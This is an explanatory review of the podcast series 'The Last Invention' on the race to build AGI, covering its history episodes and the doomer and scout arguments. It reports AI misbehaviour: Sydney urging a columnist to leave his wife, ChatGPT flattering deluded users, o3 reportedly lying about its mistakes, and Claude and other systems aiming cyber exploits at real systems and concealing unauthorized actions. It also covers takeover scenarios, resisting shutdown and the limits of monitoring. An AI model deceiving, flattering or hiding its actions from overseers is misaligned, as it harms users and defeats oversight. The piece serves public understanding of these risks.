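# "The Last Invention": a podcast series on the race to build artificial general intelligence

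## What is "The Last Invention", and who speaks in it?

*The Last Invention* is a narrative podcast about the history of artificial intelligence and the dispute over whether to build machines more capable than people. Andy Mills reported it and Gregory Warner hosts it. Longview, an independent podcast company, released the first two main episodes on 2 October 2025 and the last on 20 November. The eight main episodes run for about seven hours in total. Interview episodes followed until April 2026.

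The title comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, so people would not need to invent anything after it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and do nearly any mental task a capable person can. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than any person, and the series uses the term for one more capable than all of humanity together. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what people want it to.

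Mills sorts the people who take AGI seriously into three camps. Doomers, many of whom reject that label, want to stop people from building superintelligence. Scouts, a name Mills coined, also fear catastrophe but want society to prepare for advanced AI rather than ban it. Accelerationists want advanced AI as soon as possible, though their reasons vary considerably.

### The makers and their money

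Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Andy Mills Discusses* introduces Mills as a co-founder of *The Daily*, the New York Times's news podcast, and a producer of its technology series *Rabbit Hole*. He also produced the Times series *Caliphate* (2018) with the reporter Rukmini Callimachi, which matters more for how far to trust *The Last Invention*. *Caliphate* relied heavily on a gripping story from a single source, a Canadian man who described killing people for Islamic State in Syria, without checking it enough. In December 2020 the Times announced that it had found no corroboration of those killings, and that the episodes presenting the man's claims had not met its standards for accuracy.

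Mills later helped to make *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* (2023), which featured long interviews with people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute over gender. Its host, Megan Phelps-Roper, and another producer, Matthew Boll, also work on *The Last Invention*, which uses much the same method. *Reflector*, Longview's other podcast, mixes historical background with reporting on contested beliefs. Warner came from public radio and hosted NPR's *Rough Translation*, which reported from abroad.

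Subscribers and advertisers fund Longview. In an appeal to listeners of The Last Invention, the company calls subscriptions "the foundation of everything we do". Its listed sponsors for all eight main episodes are Ground News, an app for comparing how outlets cover a story, and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Copies of the audio also carry other advertisements, such as one for the bedding company Cozy Earth partway through the third episode, *Playing the Wrong Game* (2025).

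None of these sponsors builds AI models. Longview has a closer tie to one of the guests, Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who has warned about superintelligence since 2016. Harris previewed the series to his own large audience on launch day, in Making Sense's *The Last Invention* (2025). By July 2026, Longview was earning commission on subscriptions to Waking Up, Harris's meditation app, through a link in the same feed. The link came eight months after the main run ended and accompanied a different show, so it is weak evidence of influence, but listeners may want to know about it.

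### The tip

Episode 1 begins with an allegation from Mike Brock, a former technology executive, who told Mills that "accelerationists" in Silicon Valley plan to replace the US government with AI. Mills could not confirm parts of this. The story then turns to AI companies' openly stated goal of building AGI, which many people close to the work expect within a few years.

After *Caliphate*, the handling of Brock is reassuring, because no other episode lists Brock as a guest and the history that follows does not depend on the plot being real. The opening's drawback is that listeners first meet accelerationists as suspected conspirators, seven weeks before any of them gets an episode to explain themselves.

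### The history in episodes 2 to 5

Episode 2 starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who predicted in 1951 that machines might one day surpass human intelligence and "take control". Longview says Turing also created a test to alert people when that moment was near, and that seventy years of science fiction then made the threat feel like another film plot. This simplifies the history a little. Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think, not as an alarm. In it, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing's 1951 remark about machines taking control cites Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, so fiction had raised the idea before he did.

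Episode 3 follows AI's development through games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine up to 200 million chess positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2011 IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Neither victory led to much outside its game. Mills attributes this to the machines' method, which was to search very fast through rules and reference material that engineers had loaded into them.

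A small group, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had long preferred neural networks, which are large collections of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. In training, the network gives an answer to an example, and backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Training then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times.

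The episode's account of backpropagation is wrong in one respect. Hinton compares an old objection to a hiker who may only walk uphill and so gets stuck on a minor peak. Mills and Warner present backpropagation as letting the hiker go back down, but it only shows which way is up, so it does not free the hiker from a minor peak. Researchers later found that such traps matter much less in very large networks than the critics had feared.

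The rest of the story is broadly accurate. For decades the networks lacked data and computing power, until the internet supplied the data and graphics chips made for video games supplied the computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students entered ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, where the best programs had been getting one image in four or five wrong. They cut the error rate nearly in half, and leading opponents of neural networks changed their minds almost immediately. Hinton explains in The Last Invention that you get a much more powerful system if you give up the demand to know how it reaches its answers. The doomers' case in episode 6 starts from that tradeoff.

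Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when most of Silicon Valley found the idea embarrassing. Their program learned the arcade game *Space Invaders* using only the pixels on the screen, and after a night of training it played at a superhuman level. Google bought the company, and Elon Musk, an early investor, became alarmed.

Here the series makes its main historical claim. In The Last Invention's *Speedrun* (2025), the fourth episode, Mills and Warner argue that the race to build AGI was started by people who feared it, each of whom decided that the safest course was to get there first. The steps run as follows:

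- In 2012 the investor Peter Thiel arranged a meeting between Musk and Hassabis. Musk described settling Mars as a refuge for humanity, and Hassabis replied that AI could follow people there. Musk put money into DeepMind to keep an eye on it.
- Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself and failed. Musk then warned the press, universities and President Obama about AI, without result.
- Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed a non-profit laboratory as a counterweight to Google. Musk agreed to bankroll it, and OpenAI began in 2015.
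- In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go. Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were heading for "certain failure relative to Google". They wanted a profit-making arm to pay for computing power; Musk and Altman each wanted to run it, and Musk left in 2018.
- Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher known for worrying about safety, pushed to train a language model on 10,000 graphics chips when rich universities had a few dozen. Amodei's argument was that nobody can study the dangers of very powerful systems without having one. Late in 2020 Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic.
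- In 2022 OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. It hurried out ChatGPT on 30 November with an older model, GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was not ready. The highest bet among the staff was 100,000 users in the first weekend.

The last step is the most telling, since a company that left OpenAI over safety ended up, without releasing anything, making OpenAI move faster.

In OpenAI's case, there is strong evidence that fear of a rival's AGI was a real motive. A lawsuit made the founders' emails public, including one in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever tells Musk that OpenAI's whole purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk was asking for the power to create one.

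Fear of AI was not the only motive. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, tells Mills that the early staff included people who expected utopia as well as people who feared extinction. The quarrel over who should be chief executive looks like an ordinary fight for control. According to the episode, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT more because it feared looking like a copycat than because it feared a dangerous machine. Fear also explains DeepMind less well than the laboratories that came after it. In episode 3, Mills portrays Hassabis as a prodigy who is fascinated by intelligence, hopes for abundance and shows little dread.

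The chronology is also slightly off. *Speedrun* opens with Musk telling America's state governors in 2017 that AI threatens civilisation, and Warner adds that "not long after" Musk was racing to build it. But Musk had been funding OpenAI since 2015, so he was warning about AI and helping to build it at the same time, which makes it harder to see the building as a last resort.

The founders Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not on the guest lists. Listeners hear them in old recordings, and their motives are explained mostly by journalists who have written or are writing books about them. Mills says on air that Amodei had not yet accepted a request for an interview. The story of the Mars conversation comes from Thiel, who told it years later, and Mills compares it to a folk tale.

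*Contact* (2025), the fifth episode of The Last Invention, covers the months after ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent two hours talking to a new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. It called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had baited it with questions about its "shadow self" and dark desires, so the conversation is little evidence of how the chatbot behaved with ordinary users. Roose was most alarmed that Microsoft could not explain the behaviour afterwards.

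Mills uses Sydney to introduce alignment, but Mills and Roose use the word in two senses without distinguishing them. Roose calls Sydney misaligned because it did not act as its makers intended. Mills defines the problem as making sure that AIs want what people want. A chatbot can be misaligned in Roose's sense without wanting anything, and Roose did not come to believe that Sydney had feelings.

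The episode centres on Hinton and Bengio's change of heart. Hinton had thought AGI was perhaps fifty years away. Early in 2023, while still at Google, he came to think that digital minds were a better kind of mind. A network stores what it learns in its connection strengths, so many copies of one model can learn different things on different machines and then pool the results, exchanging billions of bits at a time. A person explaining something to another person manages a few bits a second. A stored model can also survive the loss of its hardware, because it can run again on new machines.

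That is a good reason to expect machines to surpass people, but not by itself a reason to expect harm. Bengio adds that a machine modelled on humans may have goals of its own and may not want to be shut down. Bengio admits not having seen this earlier, though papers on the danger had been available for years, and blames "motivated cognition", the habit of avoiding thoughts that make one's own work look bad. Bengio overcame it after thinking about a grandchild's future.

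The two now recommend nearly opposite remedies. Hinton would give a superintelligence something like a mother's instinct to care for humanity. Bengio is working on "Scientist AI", a system that would form theories and explain evidence but have no goals and take no actions. Their testimony carries weight because both had strong professional reasons to stay quiet, but they are only two people. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of work but is not a guest on the series, has dismissed such fears for years.

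Two Senate hearings frame the episode. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to regulate the industry, but no industry-wide law followed. In May 2025 he told them that regulation could easily go too far, while senators talked about beating China. Mills says this testimony helped rally both parties behind the race, but the recordings do not really show that, since the senators were already calling for acceleration in their own remarks.

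### The guests

Longview names 23 guests across the eight episodes. The table describes each of them at their first appearance.

| Episode | Released in 2025 | Listed guests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ready or Not | 2 October | Mike Brock (former technology executive), Kevin Roose (New York Times columnist), Geoffrey Hinton (AI pioneer), Connor Leahy (head of the AI safety start-up Conjecture), William MacAskill (philosopher), Liv Boeree (former poker champion), Sam Harris (writer and podcaster), Yoshua Bengio (AI pioneer) |
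| 2. The Signal | 2 October | Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark (physicist), Robin Hanson (economist), Karen Hao (journalist), Nick Bostrom (philosopher), Sam Harris, Justin Murphy (writer) |
| 3. Playing the Wrong Game | 9 October | Yoshua Bengio, Liv Boeree, Geoffrey Hinton, Karen Hao, Keach Hagey (Wall Street Journal reporter and biographer of Altman), Jasmine Sun (technology writer) |
| 4. Speedrun | 16 October | Karen Hao, Keach Hagey, Jasmine Sun, Yoshua Bengio, Kevin Roose, Connor Leahy |
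| 5. Contact | 23 October | Keach Hagey, Kevin Roose, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton |
| 6. The AI Doomers | 6 November | Connor Leahy, Natasha Vita-More and Max More (transhumanist thinkers), Keach Hagey, Nate Soares (AI safety researcher) |
| 7. The Scouts | 13 November | Max Tegmark, Nick Bostrom, Liv Boeree, William MacAskill |
| 8. The Accelerationists | 20 November | Olivier Oullier (neuroscientist), Guido de Croon (roboticist), Alex Williams (contributor to the site Fixing the Future), Reid Hoffman (co-founder of LinkedIn), Guillaume Verdon (physicist, known online as "Beff Jezos") |

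Guest appearances are unevenly spread, though the lists do not show how long anyone speaks. Leahy, who wants superintelligence stopped, and Bengio each appear in four episodes. All five guests in the accelerationists' episode are new to the series, so none of them spoke in the episodes on the history.

The most notable person missing from the guest list is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has argued for about two decades that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. Listeners hear him in recordings and hear others describe him, but he is not a listed guest in any of the eight episodes. Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues the case in episode 6 alongside Leahy. Longview's feed for the podcast lists no later interview with Yudkowsky up to 24 September 2026.

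## How does the series present the case for stopping?

Episode 6 spends most of its 57 minutes on Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Longview accurately bills it as "the best case for the worst case scenario". No other guest argues against them, so all the objections come from Mills.

### From the Extropians to the alarm

The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025) starts with the Extropians, a group of futurists that formed in the 1980s and spent the 1990s arguing on one of the first internet forums. Their name comes from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart. They discussed colonies on Mars, lives lasting hundreds of years, and cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's head or body in the hope that later technology can revive it. Max More, a co-founder, signed up for cryonics in 1986 and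 still wears the tag. Above all, they wanted superintelligence, which they expected to cure death and solve every other problem. The forum attracted Marvin Minsky, who had helped found the field of AI in 1956, and Shane Legg and Nick Bostrom, long before either was well known.

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the forum at 15 or 16, as More remembers it. More says he posted in the middle of the night so that his parents would not find out, and came to More's house in Orthodox Jewish dress. He had dropped out of school, and he wrote constantly and soon dominated the forum. By his early twenties he was running the Singularity Institute, which Peter Thiel later helped fund, and telling technology companies that nothing mattered more than building AI. Then, according to Leahy and the narration, he suddenly realised that nobody would be able to control it.

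Yudkowsky's views actually changed more slowly, and the change began earlier. He was an uncritical enthusiast in the late 1990s, but TIME's author note to his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) dates his work on aligning AGI to 2001. That year he also published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to design an AI whose goals would stay benevolent. The episode places his talk "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" in 2001 or 2002, but he gave it at Stanford in 2006, after about five years of work on the danger. For much of that decade he believed that superintelligence could be wonderful but that a badly designed one could be fatal, and he hoped to help build a safe one. He later lost hope that anyone would do so in time.

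The episode's version is a better story, but the true one arguably helps the doomers more, because someone who gave up on a problem after two decades of work can tell us more about it than someone who had a sudden realisation.

Soares and Leahy also describe changing their minds. Soares still calls himself a techno-optimist and favours nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets. Leahy was an accelerationist from about 16 to 19, which he compares to an emo phase, and then read a blog post by Yudkowsky and agreed with it at once. He assumed that AGI was decades away until he saw one of the GPT language models. These biographies show that doomers don't simply dislike technology. They are weaker evidence for the doomers' case than Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind in episode 5, because Leahy got the idea from Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book with him, so the three men's views are largely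 not independent.

### The argument, step by step

Leahy opens by asking why you would expect things to go well if you make something smarter than you and don't control it. He thinks the burden of proof lies with the builders. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether a risky project may go ahead, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is, so the rest of the argument has to.

**Developers grow AIs and do not understand them.** Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas training an AI produces billions of numbers. Engineers can run the system, but they cannot tell from the numbers why it does what it does. Soares and Yudkowsky call this "grown, not crafted" in their book. Leahy adds that understanding is getting worse as the systems get more capable.

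This step rests on evidence that has held up well. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer them in favour of more practical goals, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later Anthropic's team similarly turned from fully understanding models to work that could help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read their written reasoning may catch less.

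Leahy went too far in calling current understanding "basically non-existent". Anthropic's researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors built on such tools. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

**AIs already do things that nobody intended.** Soares's first example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 xAI tried to make Grok's answers less "woke", and after some goading from users it was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI plainly did not want this, but it later traced the behaviour to instructions in Grok's prompt, including one telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The case is good evidence that developers cannot predict what a small change will do, but weaker evidence that they cannot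 trace the cause afterwards.

Soares's second example is better. In long conversations, ChatGPT has told people with grandiose theories that they are brilliant, that a conspiracy is suppressing them and that they should ignore friends who tell them to sleep. Soares says that ChatGPT gives the right answer when asked directly how to treat such a person. He concludes that the system knows what is right but doesn't always do it. The inconsistency is real, but "knows" is an interpretation, since the answer to a direct question is only one more output.

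Leahy's example is o3, an OpenAI model that he uses for programming. He says it will "lie and gaslight" him about its mistakes and sometimes puts invisible characters into his code. When Mills asks whether the model is being nefarious, Leahy answers "probably not". *Transcript Metaphor Audit* (2026), an automated analysis of the episode's language, criticises him for projecting malice onto machines. His wording does invite that reading, but his argument depends only on the behaviour being unwanted.

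More serious cases came after the episode. Lindsey writes that by December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up unauthorized actions. One of the incidents Anthropic has investigated took place during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

These systems took actions, unlike the chatbots in Soares's examples, which only produced words. Lindsey adds that investigating such an incident often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time, so explaining the behaviour requires an understanding that developers still largely lack.

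**Training need not produce the goal the trainers intended.** This step in the argument is an inference, which Soares illustrates with a parable from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two aliens are watching early humans on the savanna. One predicts that humans, once they have technology, will care single-mindedly about passing on their genes, because evolution has in effect trained them to do so. The other expects them to care about many things only loosely connected with that goal. The second alien is right, since humans invented birth control and junk food, and they compete much harder for places at Ivy League universities than for places at sperm banks.

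A taste for rich food kept people healthy when food was scarce, but not once they learned to manufacture rich food. Soares argues that an AI trained to be helpful might similarly acquire a taste for certain responses from people. That taste would look like helpfulness until the AI was powerful enough to get those responses some other way. The AI might even alter people to be delighted by every exchange, much as farmers breed chickens for more breast meat.

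The parable shows that training aimed at one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this happens or how far apart the two will be. Unlike evolution, developers can notice an unwanted trait and retrain the system. A small example of both points came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The company noticed the problem within days and partly blamed the weight its training had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. Soares would answer that unwanted traits are harder to notice when the system is cleverer than the people checking it, and the monitoring problems Lindsey describes give that view some support.

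**A much smarter system with different goals from ours would control the future.** Soares says that machines that think faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves would decide what happens next, just as humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their jungle. He declines to predict how they would win. Someone in 1800 imagining the weapons of 2000 would have thought of better artillery, not nuclear bombs.

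Leahy expects people to lose control gradually, without a dramatic battle. In his account, the news becomes harder to trust, and strange events happen that nobody can explain. Companies and politicians hand more and more decisions to AIs, because those who don't will lose to those who do, until one day people find that they are no longer in control. This differs from the catastrophe in the book's title. It depends more on competition between people than on an AI with alien tastes, and some or all of humanity might survive it. Mills had asked what extinction would look like, but he does not point out that Leahy has described something else.

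In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei accepts that making an AI is more like growing than building, and that a data centre full of superhuman systems would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His disagreement is with the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, which he calls a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

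This reply is strong against anyone who claims certainty but weaker against the parable, in which humans end up with many goals and still transform the planet. Amodei also concedes that an AI might turn destructive for stranger reasons, such as taking a moral idea to an extreme or imitating the rebellious machines of science fiction. Amodei sells AI and has an interest in finding the risk manageable, but the distinction is sound. The evidence in the episode supports a serious risk, but not Soares's claim that the present course will most likely kill everyone on Earth.

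### What the lab leaders' percentages mean

Much of the episode's force comes from estimates made by the people building AI. Soares says that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really badly", and in the next sentence says that most people would object to a device with "a 25% chance of killing everybody", although things could go really badly without everybody dying.

Amodei gave the figure on stage on 17 September 2025, seven weeks before the episode. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well. He did not mention extinction. Soares's reading has some basis, since Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But Axios' *Here's how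 AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists terrorists using AI and dictators seizing power with it among the dangers, and either could go very badly yet leave most people alive.

The argument would still hold with a more careful number. Musk puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%, a figure Soares and Mills also cite. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hardly anyone would board a plane with that chance of crashing. So the slip was unnecessary, and Mills should have caught it.

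Soares also tells listeners that experts are arguing over whether the chance is closer to 95% or 10%. That leaves out a large part of the field. Yann LeCun, for example, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and says any figure is a wild guess.

Soares's best comparison is to a nearly finished bridge whose engineers put the chance of collapse at anything from 2% to 25%. He says that nobody would let people drive across it. LeCun is right that the AI figures are guesses, and this affects the comparison because real engineers would have calculated the loads. But a bridge would also stay closed if its engineers could only guess at the risk.

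### Mills's objections

Mills first asks about the benefits the world would lose by stopping: new medicines, an end to poverty, freedom from dangerous or pointless work. Leahy replies that every choice has drawbacks and that he would not accept a 20% chance of killing everyone in return for those benefits. Soares compares AI to a revolver in which, by the optimists' account, four bullets "shoot utopia" and two shoot lead. He argues that it makes sense to remove the lead bullets before pulling the trigger.

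Neither of them says how long that would take, though the length of the delay accounts for most of the harm. Yudkowsky suggested in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter who put the risk at about 1% objected that restrictions could cause hundreds of millions of deaths by delaying treatments for ageing. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is already 80 million. Reasonable people can disagree about a long ban if the risk is 1%, but it is hard to see how they could if it is 25%. The case for a long ban therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to calculate.

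Leahy is confident that the United States and China could each stop their own AI companies. American companies obey the law, and he thinks their staff would stop tomorrow if the alternative were jail: "Nerds are cowards." He says Beijing could stop its companies even more easily, and points to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who vanished from public view for months after stepping out of line. The two countries would still have to negotiate, which Leahy calls very hard but no different in kind from nuclear disarmament talks with the Soviet Union.

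This shows that China could stop, but not that it would want to. The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than Leahy makes it sound. Those treaties limited arsenals that both sides had already built, and let each keep enough to destroy the other. A ban on superintelligence would require both governments to give up a weapon, and a source of enormous wealth, before either had built it. They would have to believe that it was as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. If they did, a deal would be in each side's own interest, so part of the China problem is convincing both governments of the danger.

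Mills then suggests that stopping goes against human nature, because people chase whatever is possible, and that they made cars safer by driving them and finding out that they needed seat belts and turn signals. Soares answers that developing AI is more like loading every man, woman and child into the first car and accelerating towards a cliff. He is right to focus on whether humanity would get a second try, but he assumes that it wouldn't. Developers can learn much as carmakers did if weaker systems give clear warnings first, as the incidents with Claude may have done, but not if a system can behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

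Mills's last objection is that people throughout history have been sure the end was near, and he asks whether Soares worries that he is doing the same. Soares replies that some worlds did end, including those of the peoples of the Americas after the Spanish arrived. Scientists who warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison children were right, and the world ignored them. Others feared nuclear war, which has not come, in his view because people took the danger seriously and backed off. He says the way to tell whether a warning is justified is to check the argument. When physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they did the calculation instead of dismissing the fear because people always predict doom.

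But the physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate that the fire would lose energy too fast to spread. Soares tells Mills that the calculations for AI "look grim", but no such calculations exist. His case is a chain of plausible steps, with good evidence for the early ones. That is enough to justify the very serious investigation he asks for at that point in the interview, but his actual demand is much larger.

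### The ban, and the attacks on data centres

Soares wants lawmakers to announce their support for an international treaty against the race to superintelligence. The treaty would not restrict self-driving cars, medical research or the ChatGPT of 2025. He thinks that lab leaders who justify their work by saying they are safer than the next company should be begging the world to stop everyone, including them. Leahy wants a law against even trying to build superintelligence, like the laws against making explosives in a backyard.

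Nobody in the episode explains how an inspector would tell an illegal attempt from a permitted product. Yudkowsky's TIME article answers this by proposing to shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. These measures would be far more intrusive than the treaty sounds on air. When Soares went through the terms of a treaty with the podcaster Jim Rutt, the two compared it with a ban on enriching uranium, and Rutt tentatively concluded that the treaty would be a mistake.

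The interviews contain one aggressive proposal for enforcement, which is that the United States should find out where the chips are going and who is trying to make smarter AIs, and develop the means to sabotage those efforts. Mills doesn't challenge this, though sabotaging another nuclear power's most valued industry could start a war.

It is also relevant to a passage in episode 1 that mentions threats to attack data centres. The closest statement in Yudkowsky's published work is in the TIME article, where he discusses a country outside the agreement that is building a large cluster. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

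That is a proposal for states to enforce a treaty by military force. A listener who hears only of "threats" could easily mistake it for a threat from Yudkowsky himself or a call for private violence. The actual proposal is still alarming, because it accepts a chance of killing millions to avoid what Yudkowsky regards as the near-certain death of everyone.

The distinction took on practical importance in April 2026, when Longview released an interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors had charged with attempting to kill Sam Altman. The producers had found him months before the attack, posting as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He had written about "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer. Like Soares and Leahy, Moreno-Gama believed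 that humanity would survive only if someone stopped AGI. But Soares and Leahy ask governments to stop it, and nothing in their interviews encourages anyone to act alone.

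## How does it present the cases for preparing and for speeding up?

Most of the guests in episodes 7 and 8 want people to build superintelligence eventually. The scouts in episode 7 think that can go well if the builders stop racing and everyone else gets ready. The accelerationists in episode 8 are more afraid of going too slowly.

### Puerto Rico and the promise not to race

In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of The Last Invention, Warner traces the scouts back to a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he had co-founded to work on the dangers of powerful technologies. The people worried about superintelligence and the people building AI hardly spoke then, and each side thought the other was crazy or reckless. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had just become a surprise hit, says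 the aim was to stop them forming two camps that "throw grenades over a wall". Over lunch and wine, many found the other side more reasonable than they had expected.

Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) confirms most of this. No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. All three founders of DeepMind, which was building AI, were on the organising committee.

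Musk ended the conference by promising $10 million for research on AI safety. Tegmark says the meeting made AI safety respectable in universities, because it came to mean technical work and not just "shouting from rooftops". *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) records that two years later the institute's grant-holders were presenting research on problems such as how a machine could learn what people value.

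Mills then asks whether the people in Puerto Rico committed to avoiding a race. Tegmark says, "For sure," and reads from a list of principles. The narration adds that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who weren't in Puerto Rico, also signed the principles.

This treats two meetings as one. The principles came from the second, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, and Conn lists both Altman and Amodei as attendees. The first, in Puerto Rico, produced an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers called for research on making AI do what people want, and did not mention a race. People may well have discussed a race in Puerto Rico, but the written promise came two years later.

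The mistake changes the story because OpenAI was founded in between. The laboratories were already competing when they promised not to race, ten months after AlphaGo's victory, but listeners hear that idealists made the promise first and then gave in to competition.

They also promised less than Mills suggests. The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". A company could do that and still try as hard as it liked to win the race. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), but the principles came with no inspections or penalties, which made them easy to support.

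Tegmark has a better case with the last principle, that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". He contrasts this with the view of Amodei, who, in Tegmark's words, wants America to "crush China". Amodei has argued for keeping advanced chips from China so that democracies stay ahead, which is milder but still hard to reconcile with the principle.

Tegmark is also an odd founder for the scouts, because his institute's position is closer to Soares's than to MacAskill's. Weeks before the episode came out, the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

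### Why each company cuts corners

Liv Boeree explains why promises like these tend to fail. She blames "Moloch", a trap in which one competitor gives up something valuable to get ahead, the others have to do the same, and in the end everyone has lost it and nobody is ahead. She takes the name from a Canaanite god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children in return for money and military power. Mills gives an example from his own trade, where outlets that published angry clickbait won readers, respectable ones followed, and the public stopped trusting any of them.

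Boeree says she knows people at the AI companies who would like to test their models for longer but fear that their engineers would then leave for whichever company has the newest product. She thinks Sydney, ChatGPT's flattery and a Google image generator that drew Black Nazis all resulted from releasing models before they were ready.

The table illustrates the trap for two companies. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company it belongs to.

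| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests fully (4 instead of 3) or rushes (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had tested fully.

OpenAI's hurried release of ChatGPT fits this well. But the table assumes that a company gains by rushing alone. Boeree also says that under current conditions the contest between America and China is "a race to who can go off the cliff the fastest", and anyone who believed that would not want to rush alone. If each side came to fear its own untested system so much that the 4s became 2s, testing would be the best response to a rival who tests, and rushing would make sense only against a rival who rushes. Competitors in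 that position would need little punishment to keep them honest, but they would need a way to check on each other.

Much therefore depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is. In episode 1, Geoffrey Hinton makes the hopeful point that no government wants AI to take over, so the US and China share an interest in preventing at least that.

America and China do not have the same interest in preventing Boeree's other fear, "value lock-in". A person or country that builds an obedient superintelligence might be able to impose its values on everyone else permanently. A government can dread losing control of AI and still want to be the one that controls it. Boeree says she would rather America won if there were no other option, because she values personal freedom. Chinese officials presumably feel the same way about their own values.

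*Transcript Metaphor Audit* criticises "Moloch" for making decisions by OpenAI and Google sound inevitable. The criticism is partly fair, since each company chose its release dates. Boeree does say pressure should fall on those with the most power, but she also wants some sympathy for them.

### MacAskill on power and future people

William MacAskill co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In the series, he worries most about concentrated power. If AI speeds up research and that research improves the AI, a company with a modest lead could soon have better technology than the rest of the world combined. Mills mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's idea of a world divided between America with its AI and China with its AI. MacAskill thinks one country is more likely to win outright and in effect become the world government.

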